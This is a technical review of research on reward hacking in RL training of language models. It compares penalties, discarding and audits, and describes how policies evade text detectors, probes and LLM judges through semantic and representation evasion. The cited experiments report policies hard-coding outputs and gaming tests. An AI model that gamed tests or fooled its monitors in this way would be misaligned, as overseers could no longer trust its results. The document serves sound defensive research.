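The weak penalties left detected exploits ranked above honest failures. At λ = 1, the detector gave exploits an average score of 0.89 and failures 0.05, which makes their average rewards 0.11 and −0.05. With those scores, failures rank above exploits only when λ exceeds about 1.2. Across all settings with a λ of 2 or 10, penalties from this detector cut exploits from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.

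The ranking doesn't explain all the results. When Jiang and colleagues continued six of the λ = 1 runs to step 360, cheating fell to zero with their own detector, even though a caught exploit still ranked above a failure. Perhaps honest solutions replaced exploits because they earned about 0.99 on the problems that allowed them. With the self-report probe, half of the passing solutions were still exploits at step 360. At λ = 0.5, their detector did worse than the self-report probe even though it took more reward away from exploits, and they don't explain why.

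### Random misses and blind spots

The break-even calculation treats every exploit as equally likely to escape detection, which is true only if the detector's errors are random. In practice, the detector systematically gives some kinds of exploits low suspicion scores, and the policy can learn to produce more of those.

In the toy model, the policy again starts with 10% honest successes, 1% exploits and 89% failures, and a penalty of 1 cuts a flagged exploit's reward to 0. The detector catches 90% of exploits. If its misses are random, an exploit earns 0.1 on average, and the exploit's growth rate is about −0.001. Suppose instead that the exploit comes in two versions, one that the detector always flags (0.9% of rollouts) and one that it never flags (0.1%). Recall is still 90%. The flagged version shrinks at about −0.10, but the missed version grows at about +0.90, slightly faster than an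 exploit would with no detector.

If the detector misses exploits at random, doubling the penalty makes the exploit shrink at a rate of 0.89, but if the detector has a blind spot, the version it misses still grows at about 0.91. Discarding the flagged version or giving it a weight of 0.3 also leaves the missed version growing at about 0.90. On a prompt that the policy can't solve honestly, a detector with this blind spot only delays when exploits make up half of all outputs, from 4.6 to 6.9 units of training time.

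Penalizing the flagged version probably makes the missed version less likely too, because the two share parameters in a real network. Discarding the flagged version doesn't have this benefit, and giving it a fractional weight has the opposite effect, since that still reinforces the flagged version and anything similar.

In the 2026 experiments, the simulated detectors matched or beat real ones of similar or higher accuracy, and the difference between random errors and blind spots would explain why. Wong and colleagues built the simulated detectors by flipping a share of the true labels at random, which leaves no pattern for the policy to learn. According to the break-even table, the simulated 70% detector should do slightly worse than the probe at its usual threshold and clearly worse than the judge, which was right 86% of the time before training, but it did at least as well as both.

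Accuracy before training was also a poor guide for choosing among judges. Qwen3 235B and a more capable model, GLM 5.1, each caught 67% of exploits before training, with false positive rates of about 4%. During training, GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy, and the policies it monitored solved 19.4% of the test exercises, compared with 12.7% for those monitored by Qwen3 235B.

### A text detector that ended up ranking exploits backwards

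The clearest case of a policy shifting to exploits that a detector misses comes from Jiang and colleagues, who used a simple text detector as a penalty. The detector scored programs by the words and word pairs they contained. They measured its quality by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen exploit higher than a randomly chosen honest rollout. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means the detector tends to score honest rollouts higher than exploits.

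The text detector's AUC on passing solutions from its own training runs fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, despite a strong penalty (λ = 10). Of 344 exploits late in training, 339 scored below 0.5. Cheating had fallen to 5.6% of passing solutions over most of the first 120 steps, but it climbed back to 46% in the next 120. The words the detector relied on had mostly disappeared from the exploits, which still worked.

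The late AUC is uncertain (interval 0.08 to 0.78) because most of the remaining exploits came from a few runs. The detector almost certainly failed, though, because the one based on internal states, which was not used in these runs, still flagged 96% of the same exploits.

Another text-based detector did not fail this way. It used 22 features of the code and tests, including whether the program contained the expected outputs. Used as a penalty, it held cheating to 1.2% between steps 140 and 240, with an AUC of 0.98. A program that cheats by printing an expected output usually has to contain that output, so the policy can't easily drop this feature and keep the exploit, while it can change the wording around an exploit much more easily.

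A second detector helps only if it misses different cases from the first. In three runs where Qwen3 235B was the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same rollouts to three other judges that the policy had never trained against, and those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. Adding another language model as a judge may therefore give less protection than adding a different kind of detector.

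### First the text changes, then the representations

A probe can fail in two ways, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion and representation evasion. In semantic evasion, the policy writes exploits that the probe would have misjudged from the start. In representation evasion, the policy escapes detection through the representation drift described earlier. Scoring the same text on the original model's activations reveals semantic evasion, because the probe fails there too.

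In all runs with a probe penalty, the policy first learned to hack through semantic evasion. Representation evasion came later, after hacking had become the dominant behavior. A researcher who examined only the final model would see both kinds of evasion and could easily conclude that the changed representations had enabled the hacking.

Reinforcement learning can only select among rollouts that the policy already produces. If the detector gives some exploits low scores from the start, the first updates can favor them.

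The drift was largest at layer 22, where the probe read the activations. It was smaller at layer 18, almost absent at an earlier layer, and slightly in the opposite direction at two later ones. This suggests that a probe at a distant layer could keep working after the original one has failed, though Wong and colleagues measured the drift in only one environment.

Drift can also happen without any hacking. In one run with a low threshold, the probe penalty fully suppressed the exploit. The probe flagged about 60% of rollouts early on, all of them by mistake, and almost none by step 400. Meanwhile, the policy's representations drifted, and the probe's recall on stored examples of exploits fell from 89% to 48%. The policy had learned to avoid false alarms on honest work, which made the probe worse at catching exploits that might appear later, and the outputs alone didn't reveal this.

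### How much does each treatment reveal?

The policy isn't given the suspicion score, but it can learn about the score if rollouts with different scores get different updates. Suppose three exploits pass the tests with suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the detector flags anything above 0.5. The table shows either the reward each exploit receives or the multiple applied to its ordinary advantage A. Penalties are set to 3.

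| Treatment | Score 0.9 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded penalty | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Discard | no update | no update | A |
| Fixed weight of 0.3 | 0.3A | 0.3A | A |
| Weight of 1 − score | 0.1A | 0.4A | 0.7A |

A graded penalty rewards every small drop in suspicion, so the policy can gradually learn to look less suspicious even while all its exploits are well above the threshold. It also rewards lower suspicion in honest rollouts, including failed ones. A fixed penalty gives no credit for moving from 0.9 to 0.6 but a lot for crossing 0.5, so the policy has to happen upon a rollout below the threshold before it can learn anything about where the threshold is. Discarding reinforces the rollouts the detector misses, without pushing the policy away from the ones it catches. This fits the earlier finding that runs with discarding showed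 no representation drift, even when the policy hacked.

As a compromise, Jiang and colleagues applied the self-report probe's penalty only to scores above 0.5, increasing it with the score. Late in training, 5.2% of passing solutions cheated, compared with 0.6% when the same probe penalized all scores, and the probe's AUC had fallen to 0.78. The exemption preserved more honest solutions, but it also left low-scoring exploits unpenalized. With only six runs and an interval from 0.2% to 14.1%, the increase in cheating could be due to chance.

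None of these studies measured how fractional weights affect evasion, so the comparison here relies on arithmetic. With a fixed weight of 0.3, an exploit gains 0.7A by escaping the detector, compared with A under discarding, so the policy has less to learn from a miss. A weight that falls smoothly as suspicion rises works more like a graded penalty, because the policy can gain by making an exploit look slightly less suspicious. However, going from most to least suspicious gains at most A, while a penalty can make that difference as large as the trainer likes.

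With a fractional weight, the policy can benefit from an exploit without evading detection, just as it could under Wong and colleagues' weakest penalties, so the weaker incentive to evade offers little reassurance.

If a smooth weight also applies to negative advantages, training does the least to discourage the failures that look most suspicious, which could raise the false positive rate over time.

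### When discarding removes too much

Discarding fails in its own way when the detector flags nearly every rollout. In the 2025 study, this happened with the judge, as described earlier, and in a run with a probe, where the policy began hacking after the share of discarded rollouts rose above half.

False positives shrink the batch and also raise the share of exploits among the rollouts that the update can reinforce. Suppose a batch of 256 contains about 51 honest successes and 51 exploits, or 20% each. A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 leaves about 46 honest successes and 5 exploits, so exploits make up a tenth of the rollouts that can be reinforced. If the policy's style then changes so that the detector flags 90% of honest rollouts too, about 5 of each remain and exploits make up half.

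Sampling more rollouts until the batch is full again would make the update less noisy, but exploits would still be half of the successes in the batch. High recall alone can't fix this, because the share of exploits also depends on how many honest successes the detector wrongly flags. With a recall of 0.95 and the same false positive rate, exploits would still make up a third of the successes.

If the missed exploits have something in common, such as a style that the detector handles badly, reinforcing them produces more rollouts in that style. The detector can then miss more exploits, which are reinforced in turn.

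### Is it really evasion?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) that a probe's score may fall because training changes what the model represents as deceptive, rather than because the policy is getting around the probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a blog post reviewing research on training against a model's internals, describes their argument and experiments.

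In the policy gradient update Σ Aᵢ ∇θ log π(oᵢ | q), the suspicion score affects only the advantage Aᵢ, and no gradient passes through the probe. The penalty can therefore make one text less likely than another, but it does not directly train the policy to write the same text with different activations.

Taufeeque and colleagues then trained models to write Python functions with the test case visible and a length penalty that made hard-coding the answer the best strategy. Even without a probe penalty, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, and the share of responses that endorsed hard-coding as acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. A new probe trained on the same task still detected hard-coding perfectly, so the models still encoded it but no longer seemed to represent it as deceptive. Adding a probe penalty did not increase this drift.

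This explanation fits the results of Wong and colleagues less well. If drift were just a side effect of learning to hack, their runs with discarding that learned to hack should have drifted too, but they didn't. It is also hard to explain this way why one run drifted without hacking, or why drift was concentrated around the probe's own layer. Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to cause representation evasion.

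The difference may come from how easily the policy can find honest solutions. The blog post uses this to explain another disagreement, with an experiment that rewarded only harmful outputs that escaped a probe. About 30% of the evasion in that experiment persisted when the researchers ran identical text through both the original and the trained model. Honest behavior could earn no reward there. Wong and colleagues' exercises fall somewhere in between, since the policy could solve only about 20% of them at the start.

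*No, detached linear probes won't save us*, another blog post, objects to the theoretical argument. Reinforcement learning is meant for cases where no gradient passes through the reward, and it still finds what the reward favors. A commenter replied that a network's internal directions can be rotated without changing its outputs, so rewarding certain outputs doesn't favor one set of activations over another. The reply is right about a single update, where the same network produced every rollout and the text determines the activations. Over many updates, though, a feedback loop is possible. If an update happens to lower the probe's score for some kind of text, that text gets a higher reward next time, and reinforcing it may push the representations further in the same direction.

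The post also suggests that even one missed exploit in 10,000 rollouts is too many. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* offers contrary evidence. In its experiment, the policy almost never produced well-hidden exploits, so training had almost nothing to reinforce.

Both could be right, depending on the length of the run. With 256 rollouts per step, a run of 400 steps would contain about ten rollouts of an exploit that occurs once in 10,000. The run_tests() exploit started at 0.09%, or about 18 attempts in the first 80 steps, and hacking in the 2025 study began to rise sharply at roughly that point. A much longer run would include as many attempts at the rarer exploit.

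## What does each treatment cost in capability?

Where exploits are easy to find, doing nothing about them usually harms capability more than any treatment does. A policy that earns its reward by replacing tests, for example, gets little practice at programming. Wu and Tang tested their trained policies on problems where rewriting the tests was impossible. Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the LeetCode test problems after training without any treatment and 12.0% after training with the multiplicative penalty. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside its training data, it scored 57.3% without the penalty and 65.2% with it.

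The treatments also reduce capability, because every detector flags some honest rollouts. The update is then based on fewer samples, and some groups lose their only success and give no signal. If the detector tends to flag one kind of work, the policy also gets less training on it.

### Fewer samples and lost signal

Effective sample size puts a number on the loss of samples. If rollout i has weight wᵢ, it is

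n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of equally weighted rollouts whose average would be just as noisy as the weighted one. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the detector flags 30% of a batch of 256, or about 77 rollouts. Dropping them leaves an n_eff of 179. If the trainer instead gives them a weight of 0.5, the weights sum to 217.6 and their squares to 198.4, so n_eff is 217.6² / 198.4 ≈ 239. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of n_eff, so dropping the flagged rollouts increases noise by about 20%, while halving their weight increases it by about 4%.

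The formula assumes that all rollouts are equally informative, which isn't true in GRPO. If a group of 16 has a single success, that rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so losing the success matters far more than losing a failure. The coding probe at its lowest threshold flags about 40% of honest rollouts. Suppose all 16 rollouts are honest, and the probe flags the success and six of the 15 failures. The success has a reward of 3.5 and each failure has a reward of 0.5.

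| Treatment of flagged rollouts | Honest success (flagged) | Six flagged failures | Nine other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Weight of 0.5 | +1.94 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Discard before computing advantages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |

The fractional weight preserves half of the push toward the solution. Discarding leaves nine identical failures, so the group contributes nothing to the update. The penalty leaves a signal, but that signal reflects what the detector flagged. The solution and the nine unflagged failures end up with the same reward, so the update reinforces all ten equally.

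Keeping groups that provide no training signal seems to reduce capability in practice. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, keeps sampling prompts until every group in the batch contains both successes and failures. Adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 points, the largest gain from any single change in the paper. The paper added its changes one after another, so the size of each gain depends partly on the order.

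A trainer who discards suspicious rollouts could refill the batch in the same way, though this requires generating more text. But refilling replaces a lost group with one from a different prompt, so if the detector flags every honest solution to some problem, that problem never gets back into the batch.

### Why a false penalty tends to cost more than a false discard

The 2025 coding study compared the two treatments with detectors of varying accuracy. At equal accuracy, discarding kept 2.3 percentage points more task performance than penalizing (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). Task performance rose with detector accuracy under both treatments, with a correlation of 0.83 for discarding and 0.75 for penalizing.

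With a perfect detector, policies trained with either treatment outperformed one trained in an environment without the loophole. The study offers two guesses why: the policy may try something like hacking even where no loophole exists, or hacking may go along with poor reasoning. Because of this margin, a policy trained with a slightly imperfect detector could still do as well as the one trained without the loophole.

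The interval for the 2.3-point difference nearly reaches zero, and each setting had only three seeds. Discarding also let hacking emerge in more runs, so the result is little evidence of which treatment is better overall. The difference is, however, consistent with how GRPO assigns credit.

Every token in a program shares one advantage, so penalizing a wrongly flagged program makes its imports, loop and algorithm all less likely. Penalizing a real exploit also makes its legitimate parts less likely, such as a correct function signature. Much of this effect cancels over many rollouts, because the same legitimate parts also appear in unflagged programs with higher advantages. The remaining penalty falls on whatever distinguishes the flagged programs. With an inaccurate detector, the canceling takes more samples, because the penalties vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code.

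This rough calculation assumes a batch of 256 rollouts without exploits, in which 20% of the programs pass and earn 3 points each, and a detector that flags 30% of the programs at random. Rewards for passing have a variance of 9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.44. A penalty of 3 points for each flagged program adds 9 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.89, so only 43% of the total variance comes from whether programs solve the exercise. The batch is then about as useful for learning the task as 111 rollouts without false flags, compared with 179 if flagged programs are discarded and 239 if they are given a weight of 0.5.

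A penalty of 1.5 would leave the equivalent of 193 rollouts, slightly more than discarding would. So penalties don't always reduce capability more than discarding does, but those large enough to remove the incentive to hack usually will.

The 2025 study suggests scoring parts of the output separately, which would avoid penalizing code that isn't part of an exploit. However, it notes that token-level detectors are harder to design for realistic exploits.

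Discarding suspicious samples can reduce performance surprisingly little, even with a poor detector. In the medical chat task from Wong and colleagues, the improved probe setup used a threshold that flagged 48% of honest answers. Performance was only 1.2 points below that of a policy trained without a detector, though the easier training problems in that setup may have made up for part of the loss. The judge setup also suppressed the hacking, with no measurable loss in performance. This result is somewhat at odds with their general conclusion that no method fully stopped hacking without some loss in performance.

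### Can losing honest successes cause hacking?

Without using a detector, Wu and Tang capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10, and did not limit the exploits. In both models they trained, lower caps shortened the policy's early return to honest attempts and made hacking take over sooner.

The test used a mix of easy and medium problems. Without a cap, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did return. So for Phi-4-mini, withholding reward for honest work caused hacking that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

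A detector that discards honest successes withholds the same reward, so discarding samples can also encourage exploits. But I would not take the comparison too far.

The cap removed only correct rollouts, whereas a detector also removes exploits. In the toy model, honest successes gain on an exploit as long as the detector discards a larger share of exploits than of honest successes. Any detector that is better than chance on both meets this condition. A cap also discards a larger share of successes as the policy improves, because it allows only a fixed number of them.

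The cap experiment is a much closer match for a detector with a blind spot. If the probe discards 40% of honest successes and misses one kind of exploit entirely, each honest success is reinforced on average only 60% as much as each rollout that uses the missed exploit. Nobody seems to have tested this with a real detector while holding everything else fixed.

Making honest reward easier to earn reduced hacking and improved final performance in experiments by Wong and colleagues. They built three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained policy solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the exercises. Without a detector, hacking took over all the runs on the hardest set and 60% of those on the easiest, where it also came about 70 steps later and final performance was 4 points higher. Extending the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier exercises probably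 did more than delay hacking.

But easier problems don't reliably help. Llama-3.2-3B went back to reward hacking on them, and they made the probe setup slightly worse in Wong and colleagues' biography task.

### Honest code that looks suspicious

A false positive rate measured before training can underestimate the rate on programs the policy writes later. Jiang and colleagues checked this on programs from late in the runs that used the word-based text detector as a penalty. They applied two detectors that read only the code and tests. One was the 22-feature detector described earlier, and the other used 7 features, such as whether the program contains the expected outputs.

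| Detector | Honest test cases scoring above 0.5 | Honest passing rollouts scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 features | 7% | 17% |
| 22 features | 3% | 9% |

The choice of programs may explain part of the gap, since every rollout in the last column had passed the visible tests, while the honest test cases apparently included failures. Still, a trainer who relied on the test figures would have expected fewer than half the false alarms that occurred.

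Higher suspicion doesn't necessarily lower capability. When Jiang and colleagues used these two detectors as penalties, the policies honestly solved 32% to 33% of held-out problems between steps 140 and 240, compared with about 25% when the penalty came from the team's own detector. Perhaps the policies could easily write honest code without the features that raised suspicion.

With a penalty weight of 10, the self-report probe subtracted an average of 1.99 points from honest passing programs late in the first 120 steps, more than the 1 point they earned for passing. Jiang and colleagues' own detector subtracted 0.05. They then continued ten pairs of runs. The figures for those runs are percentages of attempts on held-out problems.

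| Step | Honest passes, own detector | Honest passes, self-report probe | Empty solutions, own detector | Empty solutions, self-report probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24.3 | 18.5 | 26 | 41 |
| 240 | 26.7 | 7.2 | 17 | 74 |
| 360 | 21.8 | 2.2 | 21 | 90 |

With the self-report probe, most policies stopped submitting programs. Cheating also fell to zero, so a trainer who tracked only the hacking rate would have called these runs a success. One of the ten runs with their own detector ended the same way.

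Only 2.9% of the honest passing programs had a self-report score of 0.5 or more. Most of the damage came from scores around 0.2, which the penalty multiplied by ten but no sensible threshold would flag. Discarding everything above 0.5 would have lost very few honest programs at that point in training, so the same detector can do little harm to capability with one treatment and severe harm with another. Jiang and colleagues didn't run that comparison, but they did refit the probe on more complete labels. With the same penalty weight, the policies still solved 26.2% of problems honestly between steps 260 and 360.

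### When the losses fall on one kind of work

A detector's overall false positive rate doesn't show whether its false positives are concentrated on hard problems. Suppose a batch has 40 honest successes on easy problems and 10 on hard ones, and the detector flags 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Overall, it flags 20% of honest successes. If the trainer discards them, 36 easy and 4 hard successes remain, and the share from hard problems drops from 20% to 10%. If the trainer instead gives flagged samples a weight of 0.5, the weighted share drops only to about 16%.

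GRPO reduces this effect as long as at least one success remains in the group. Two successes in a group of 16 have a combined advantage of 5.29. If the detector removes one, the other has an advantage of 3.74, so the group's push toward the solution falls by about 29% instead of half.

The best-documented case of systematic exclusion removes outputs because they are truncated, not because they are suspicious. Reasoning models sometimes reach the length limit before giving an answer, and trainers usually give these truncated outputs a low reward. *DAPO* argues that this adds noise because it punishes sound reasoning for its length alone. Its overlong filter instead leaves truncated outputs out of the loss. With the filter, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 36 points, and training became more stable.

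*DAPO* also proposes a graded length penalty. The penalty is zero for outputs of up to 16,384 tokens, then rises steadily to 1 point at 20,480 tokens, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens receives a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. Unlike the mask, this penalty gives the policy an incentive to finish sooner.

Open-R1, Hugging Face's public project to reproduce the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also found the mask useful. lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, called it "essential to stability" in experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. Runs that made four updates on each batch were unstable without the mask and mostly stable with it, though the policy still wrote endless gibberish on some prompts. In one run with the mask, however, training rewards kept rising while scores on two mathematics benchmarks rose at first and then fell.

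kalomaze suspects the mask. Harder problems need longer reasoning, so masking long outputs removes hard problems more often than easy ones. It also creates no pressure against length, and users of the finished model have no such mask. kalomaze adds that, according to the documentation of the training library verl, *DAPO*'s best run didn't use the filter at all.

kalomaze also concedes that there are too many confounding variables to prove that the mask was at fault. The Open-R1 team suspected a mismatch between the training and test problems, or the wrong level of difficulty. Removing the easiest problems improved the benchmark scores, and on *DAPO*'s own dataset, rewards and benchmark scores rose together. This fits kalomaze's account in one way, because it restores practice on hard problems. But harder problems also led to longer outputs, and presumably to more masking, which should have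 made things worse. The team later credited larger batches with fixing the decline, and kalomaze reads the same graphs as showing no steady improvement with batch size.

Removing easy problems is also the opposite of what helped Wong and colleagues. The Open-R1 runs had no known exploit competing with honest solutions, so scarce reward for honest solutions was less dangerous there.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four stages with increasing length limits. At each stage, they started two runs from the same model, one that masked truncated outputs and one that gave them a negative reward.

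| Length limit (tokens) | Effect of masking compared with a negative reward |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | Clear benefit |
| 16,000 | Smaller benefit |
| 24,000 | Almost no difference |
| 32,000 | Worse on all four benchmarks, by 1.2 to 2.9 points |

At the shortest limit, about 30% of outputs were too long at the start of training, and many of them were probably sound reasoning that needed more tokens. At the longest limit, an unfinished output is more likely to be a real failure, and masking it removes a deserved negative reward. The differences at 32,000 tokens are small, and each comes from a single pair of runs, but all four are in the same direction. When Liu and colleagues let the finished models write up to 64,000 tokens, the gap on the two mathematics benchmarks shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6 and 0.3. So part of the gap seems to have arisen because the policy trained with the mask hit the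 length limit more often.

In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained with the mask, with the graded length penalty and with neither. The mask produced the longest responses, which directly supports the point about pressure.

A suspicion detector can exclude long answers even when no one has set a length limit. In the 2025 run where the judge eventually flagged nearly every rollout, it was right far less than half the time on the longest answers. Discarding the flagged samples removed most of the policy's training on long solutions, whether or not they were honest.

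## How should weights and thresholds be chosen for a training run?

Reward correction and weights of the form 1 − s both treat the suspicion score s as the probability that a rollout is an exploit. Most detectors' scores aren't probabilities, so the trainer has to convert them and update the conversion as the policy changes.

### From a score to a probability

A detector can rank rollouts well and still give probabilities that are far off. One cause is that exploits are rare in most data, so developers often balance the classes in training, for example by showing the detector as many exploits as honest rollouts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which uses probes to check model reasoning, points out that balancing shifts the scale of the scores, and therefore does not report calibration error.

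The probability that a given score implies can change greatly with the share of exploits in the data. If a probe learned from equal numbers of exploits and legitimate rollouts, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a rollout from a balanced sample is an exploit. If exploits make up 1% of the policy's rollouts, multiplying those odds by 1/99 gives a probability of about 2%. If they make up 10%, the probability is about 21%.

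Fine-tuning a detector on labeled exploits can improve its ranking of rollouts but make its probability estimates worse. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to recognize reward hacking and tested it on data sources left out of training. Its average AUC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but its log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, worsened from 0.55 to 1.37.

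To calibrate a detector, the trainer can:

1. draw a random sample of recent rollouts and label them with the best check available, such as the real tests or a person
2. fit a curve that turns a score into the observed frequency of exploits
3. check the curve on labeled rollouts left out of the fit
4. repeat this as the policy changes.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never goes down, so it can correct more kinds of error, but *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) notes that it introduces more variance. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared such methods on the combined scores of language-model judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values, which is likely to be a problem with a judge that returns whole numbers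 from 0 to 10. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Platt scaling cut the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 0.111 to 0.060, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.088.

### Why a fixed weight goes out of date

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and exploits make up 1% of rollouts. Out of 10,000 rollouts, it flags 90 of the 100 exploits and 495 of the 9,900 honest rollouts. So 90 of the 585 flagged rollouts, or about 15%, are exploits.

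Later in training, exploits make up 30% of rollouts. The same detector now flags 2,700 exploits and 350 honest rollouts, so a flagged rollout is an exploit with a probability of 89%. In general, with recall q, false positive rate f and exploit share e, the probability is

qe / (qe + f(1 − e))

A weight equal to the probability that a flagged rollout is honest should therefore be 0.85 at first and 0.11 later. A trainer who fixes it at 0.85 leaves flagged exploits almost at full strength when they become common. Fixing it at 0.11 discards most of the signal from flagged honest rollouts at the start. If the down-weighting works, exploits become rare again and the weight should go back up.

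The flag rate F gives a cheap estimate of the exploit share:

e = (F − f) / (q − f)

In the example, flag rates of 5.85% and 30.5% give exploit shares of 1% and 30%. But this assumes that the detector's error rates haven't changed, which the flag rate alone can't show. The flag rate would also be 30.5% if exploits were still at 1% and the detector had begun to flag 30% of honest rollouts, like the judge that eventually flagged nearly everything.

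A monitor's recall can also differ between policies. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to give a 2% false positive rate before reinforcement learning. On one set of programming problems, with the policy's reasoning hidden, the Claude Haiku 4.5 monitor caught 86% of the exploits by gpt-oss-20b but 61% of those by character-trained models. The paper attributes the gaps between models mostly to which tasks each one hacks.

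### What is a doubtful success worth?

Reward correction changes only the rewards of programs that pass the tests, so it needs the probability h that a flagged program that passed is an exploit. Suppose 20% of rollouts are honest successes and the detector flags 5% of them, or 1% of all rollouts. If exploits make up 1% of rollouts, the detector flags 90% of them, or 0.9% of all rollouts, so h is 0.9/1.9, or 47%. The earlier figure of 15% was lower because it also counted flagged programs that failed the tests. If exploits make up 30% of rollouts, h is 96%.

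By the same rule as in the first section, the expected true reward is

(1 − h) × 3.5 + h × 0.5 = 3.5 − 3h

That is 2.1 at the earlier stage and 0.6 at the later one, for the same program with the same score.

The trainer can use this number as the reward, or can leave the reward alone and multiply the advantage by the probability of honesty, 1 − h. The choice depends on how costly each kind of mistake is. Let A be the advantage an honest success should get, and let −c be the advantage an exploit should get. The average over the two possibilities is

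(1 − h)A − hc

Multiplying the advantage by 1 − h keeps only the first term, which sets c to zero. This assumes that a known exploit should have no effect on the update, and that there is no harm in leaving it as common as it already is.

Using the expected true reward assumes that an exploit is exactly as bad as an honest failure, so awarding three undeserved points is as bad as withholding three deserved ones. Without division by the standard deviation, A is 3(1 − v) and c is 3v, where v is the group's average chance of a deserved success. The update discourages a doubtful success when h, the chance that it is an exploit, exceeds 1 − v. That threshold is 90% on a hard prompt with v = 0.1 and 40% on an easy prompt with v = 0.6. The correction is therefore most lenient on hard prompts, where exploits compete with the fewest deserved successes.

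Experiments suggest this is too lenient. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, resumed training in the run_tests() environment from a policy whose rollouts were already about a quarter exploits. In one set of three runs, they checked every passing program against the real tests and gave each exploit its true reward of 0.5. After 40 steps, exploits still made up 21%, 1% and 8% of rollouts. When they gave exploits a reward of −2.5 instead, hacking disappeared.

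The value −2.5 is a deduction of 6. When every success in a group is an exploit, as in the earlier group of four, this deduction reverses the advantages, while the true reward of 0.5 only removes the signal.

A trainer can put the same value into the formula for doubtful successes, which becomes 3.5 − 6h. A success with h = 47% then earns 0.66, and above 50% it earns less than an honest failure. A trainer has reason to set the penalty for an exploit higher than a single update would suggest, because a reinforced exploit comes back more often in later batches, while the policy can usually try an honest solution again. How much higher is a matter of judgment, and the best value probably differs between environments.

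### Random audits

Instead of relying on an estimate for every doubtful rollout, the trainer can find out the truth about some of them. A random share goes to a stronger judge or a person, and each audited rollout counts for more, to stand in for the ones nobody checked. If r is the original reward, r* the audited reward and p the chance of an audit, the estimate is

r̃ = r + (m/p)(r* − r)

where m is 1 if the rollout was audited and 0 otherwise. The average of r̃ is r*, and its variance is

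((1 − p)/p)(r* − r)²

For an exploit with an original reward of 3.5 and a true reward of 0.5, this gives:

| Chance of an audit | Reward if audited | Reward if not | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 0.25 | −8.5 | 3.5 | 27 |
| 0.1 | −26.5 | 3.5 | 81 |

All three rows average 0.5. At an audit chance of 0.25, the standard deviation is 5.2 points, more than the whole reward for passing.

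A better starting guess reduces the noise. If h is 47%, the trainer can start from the expected true reward of 2.1 instead of r. With an audit chance of 0.25, this lowers the variance from auditing, averaged over exploits and honest successes, from 12.8 to 6.7. The estimate stays right on average even if h is wrong, as long as the trainer fixes the guess before choosing what to audit.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation biases the method. In an example from Li and colleagues, a group has four exploits and four failures, and the audit finds one of the exploits. The large deduction gives that exploit an advantage of −2.42, but the three unaudited exploits get +0.59 each, more than the +0.17 that each failure gets. They show that the bias can be avoided by auditing whole groups and scaling up the change in the normalized advantages instead of the change in reward.

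Even unbiased audits have drawbacks. In the Countdown-Code environment, Li and colleagues audited 28% of passing rollouts at random, used inverse weights and left out the standard deviation. Exploits fell below 1% of rollouts in all three runs, but the trained policies solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer held-out problems than policies trained with a less random scheme at the same audit rate. Moya and colleagues also warn that small audit probabilities can make a single correction so noisy that it fails to oppose hacking.

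The less random scheme audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing rollouts, until the budget runs out. A missed exploit does the most damage in these groups because a success gets a larger advantage when fewer other rollouts in its group pass. Each exploit the audit finds receives the fixed low reward, with no inverse weight.

In the run_tests() environment, auditing a third of the passing rollouts in this order removed hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing the same share at random, with the same fixed reward of −2.5, left exploits in 46% to 56% of rollouts. When only a tenth of the passing rollouts were audited in this order, hacking persisted in both runs. Li and colleagues had a reliable check and no suspicion score, so it is unclear how well the scheme would combine with a gray zone.

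### How reliable are detectors?

Quan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of detectors so far. They asked six off-the-shelf language models to estimate the probability of reward hacking in each of 5,021 responses from six datasets. The AUC ranged from 0.817 to 0.962. At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%, so a threshold that suits one detector can be useless for another.

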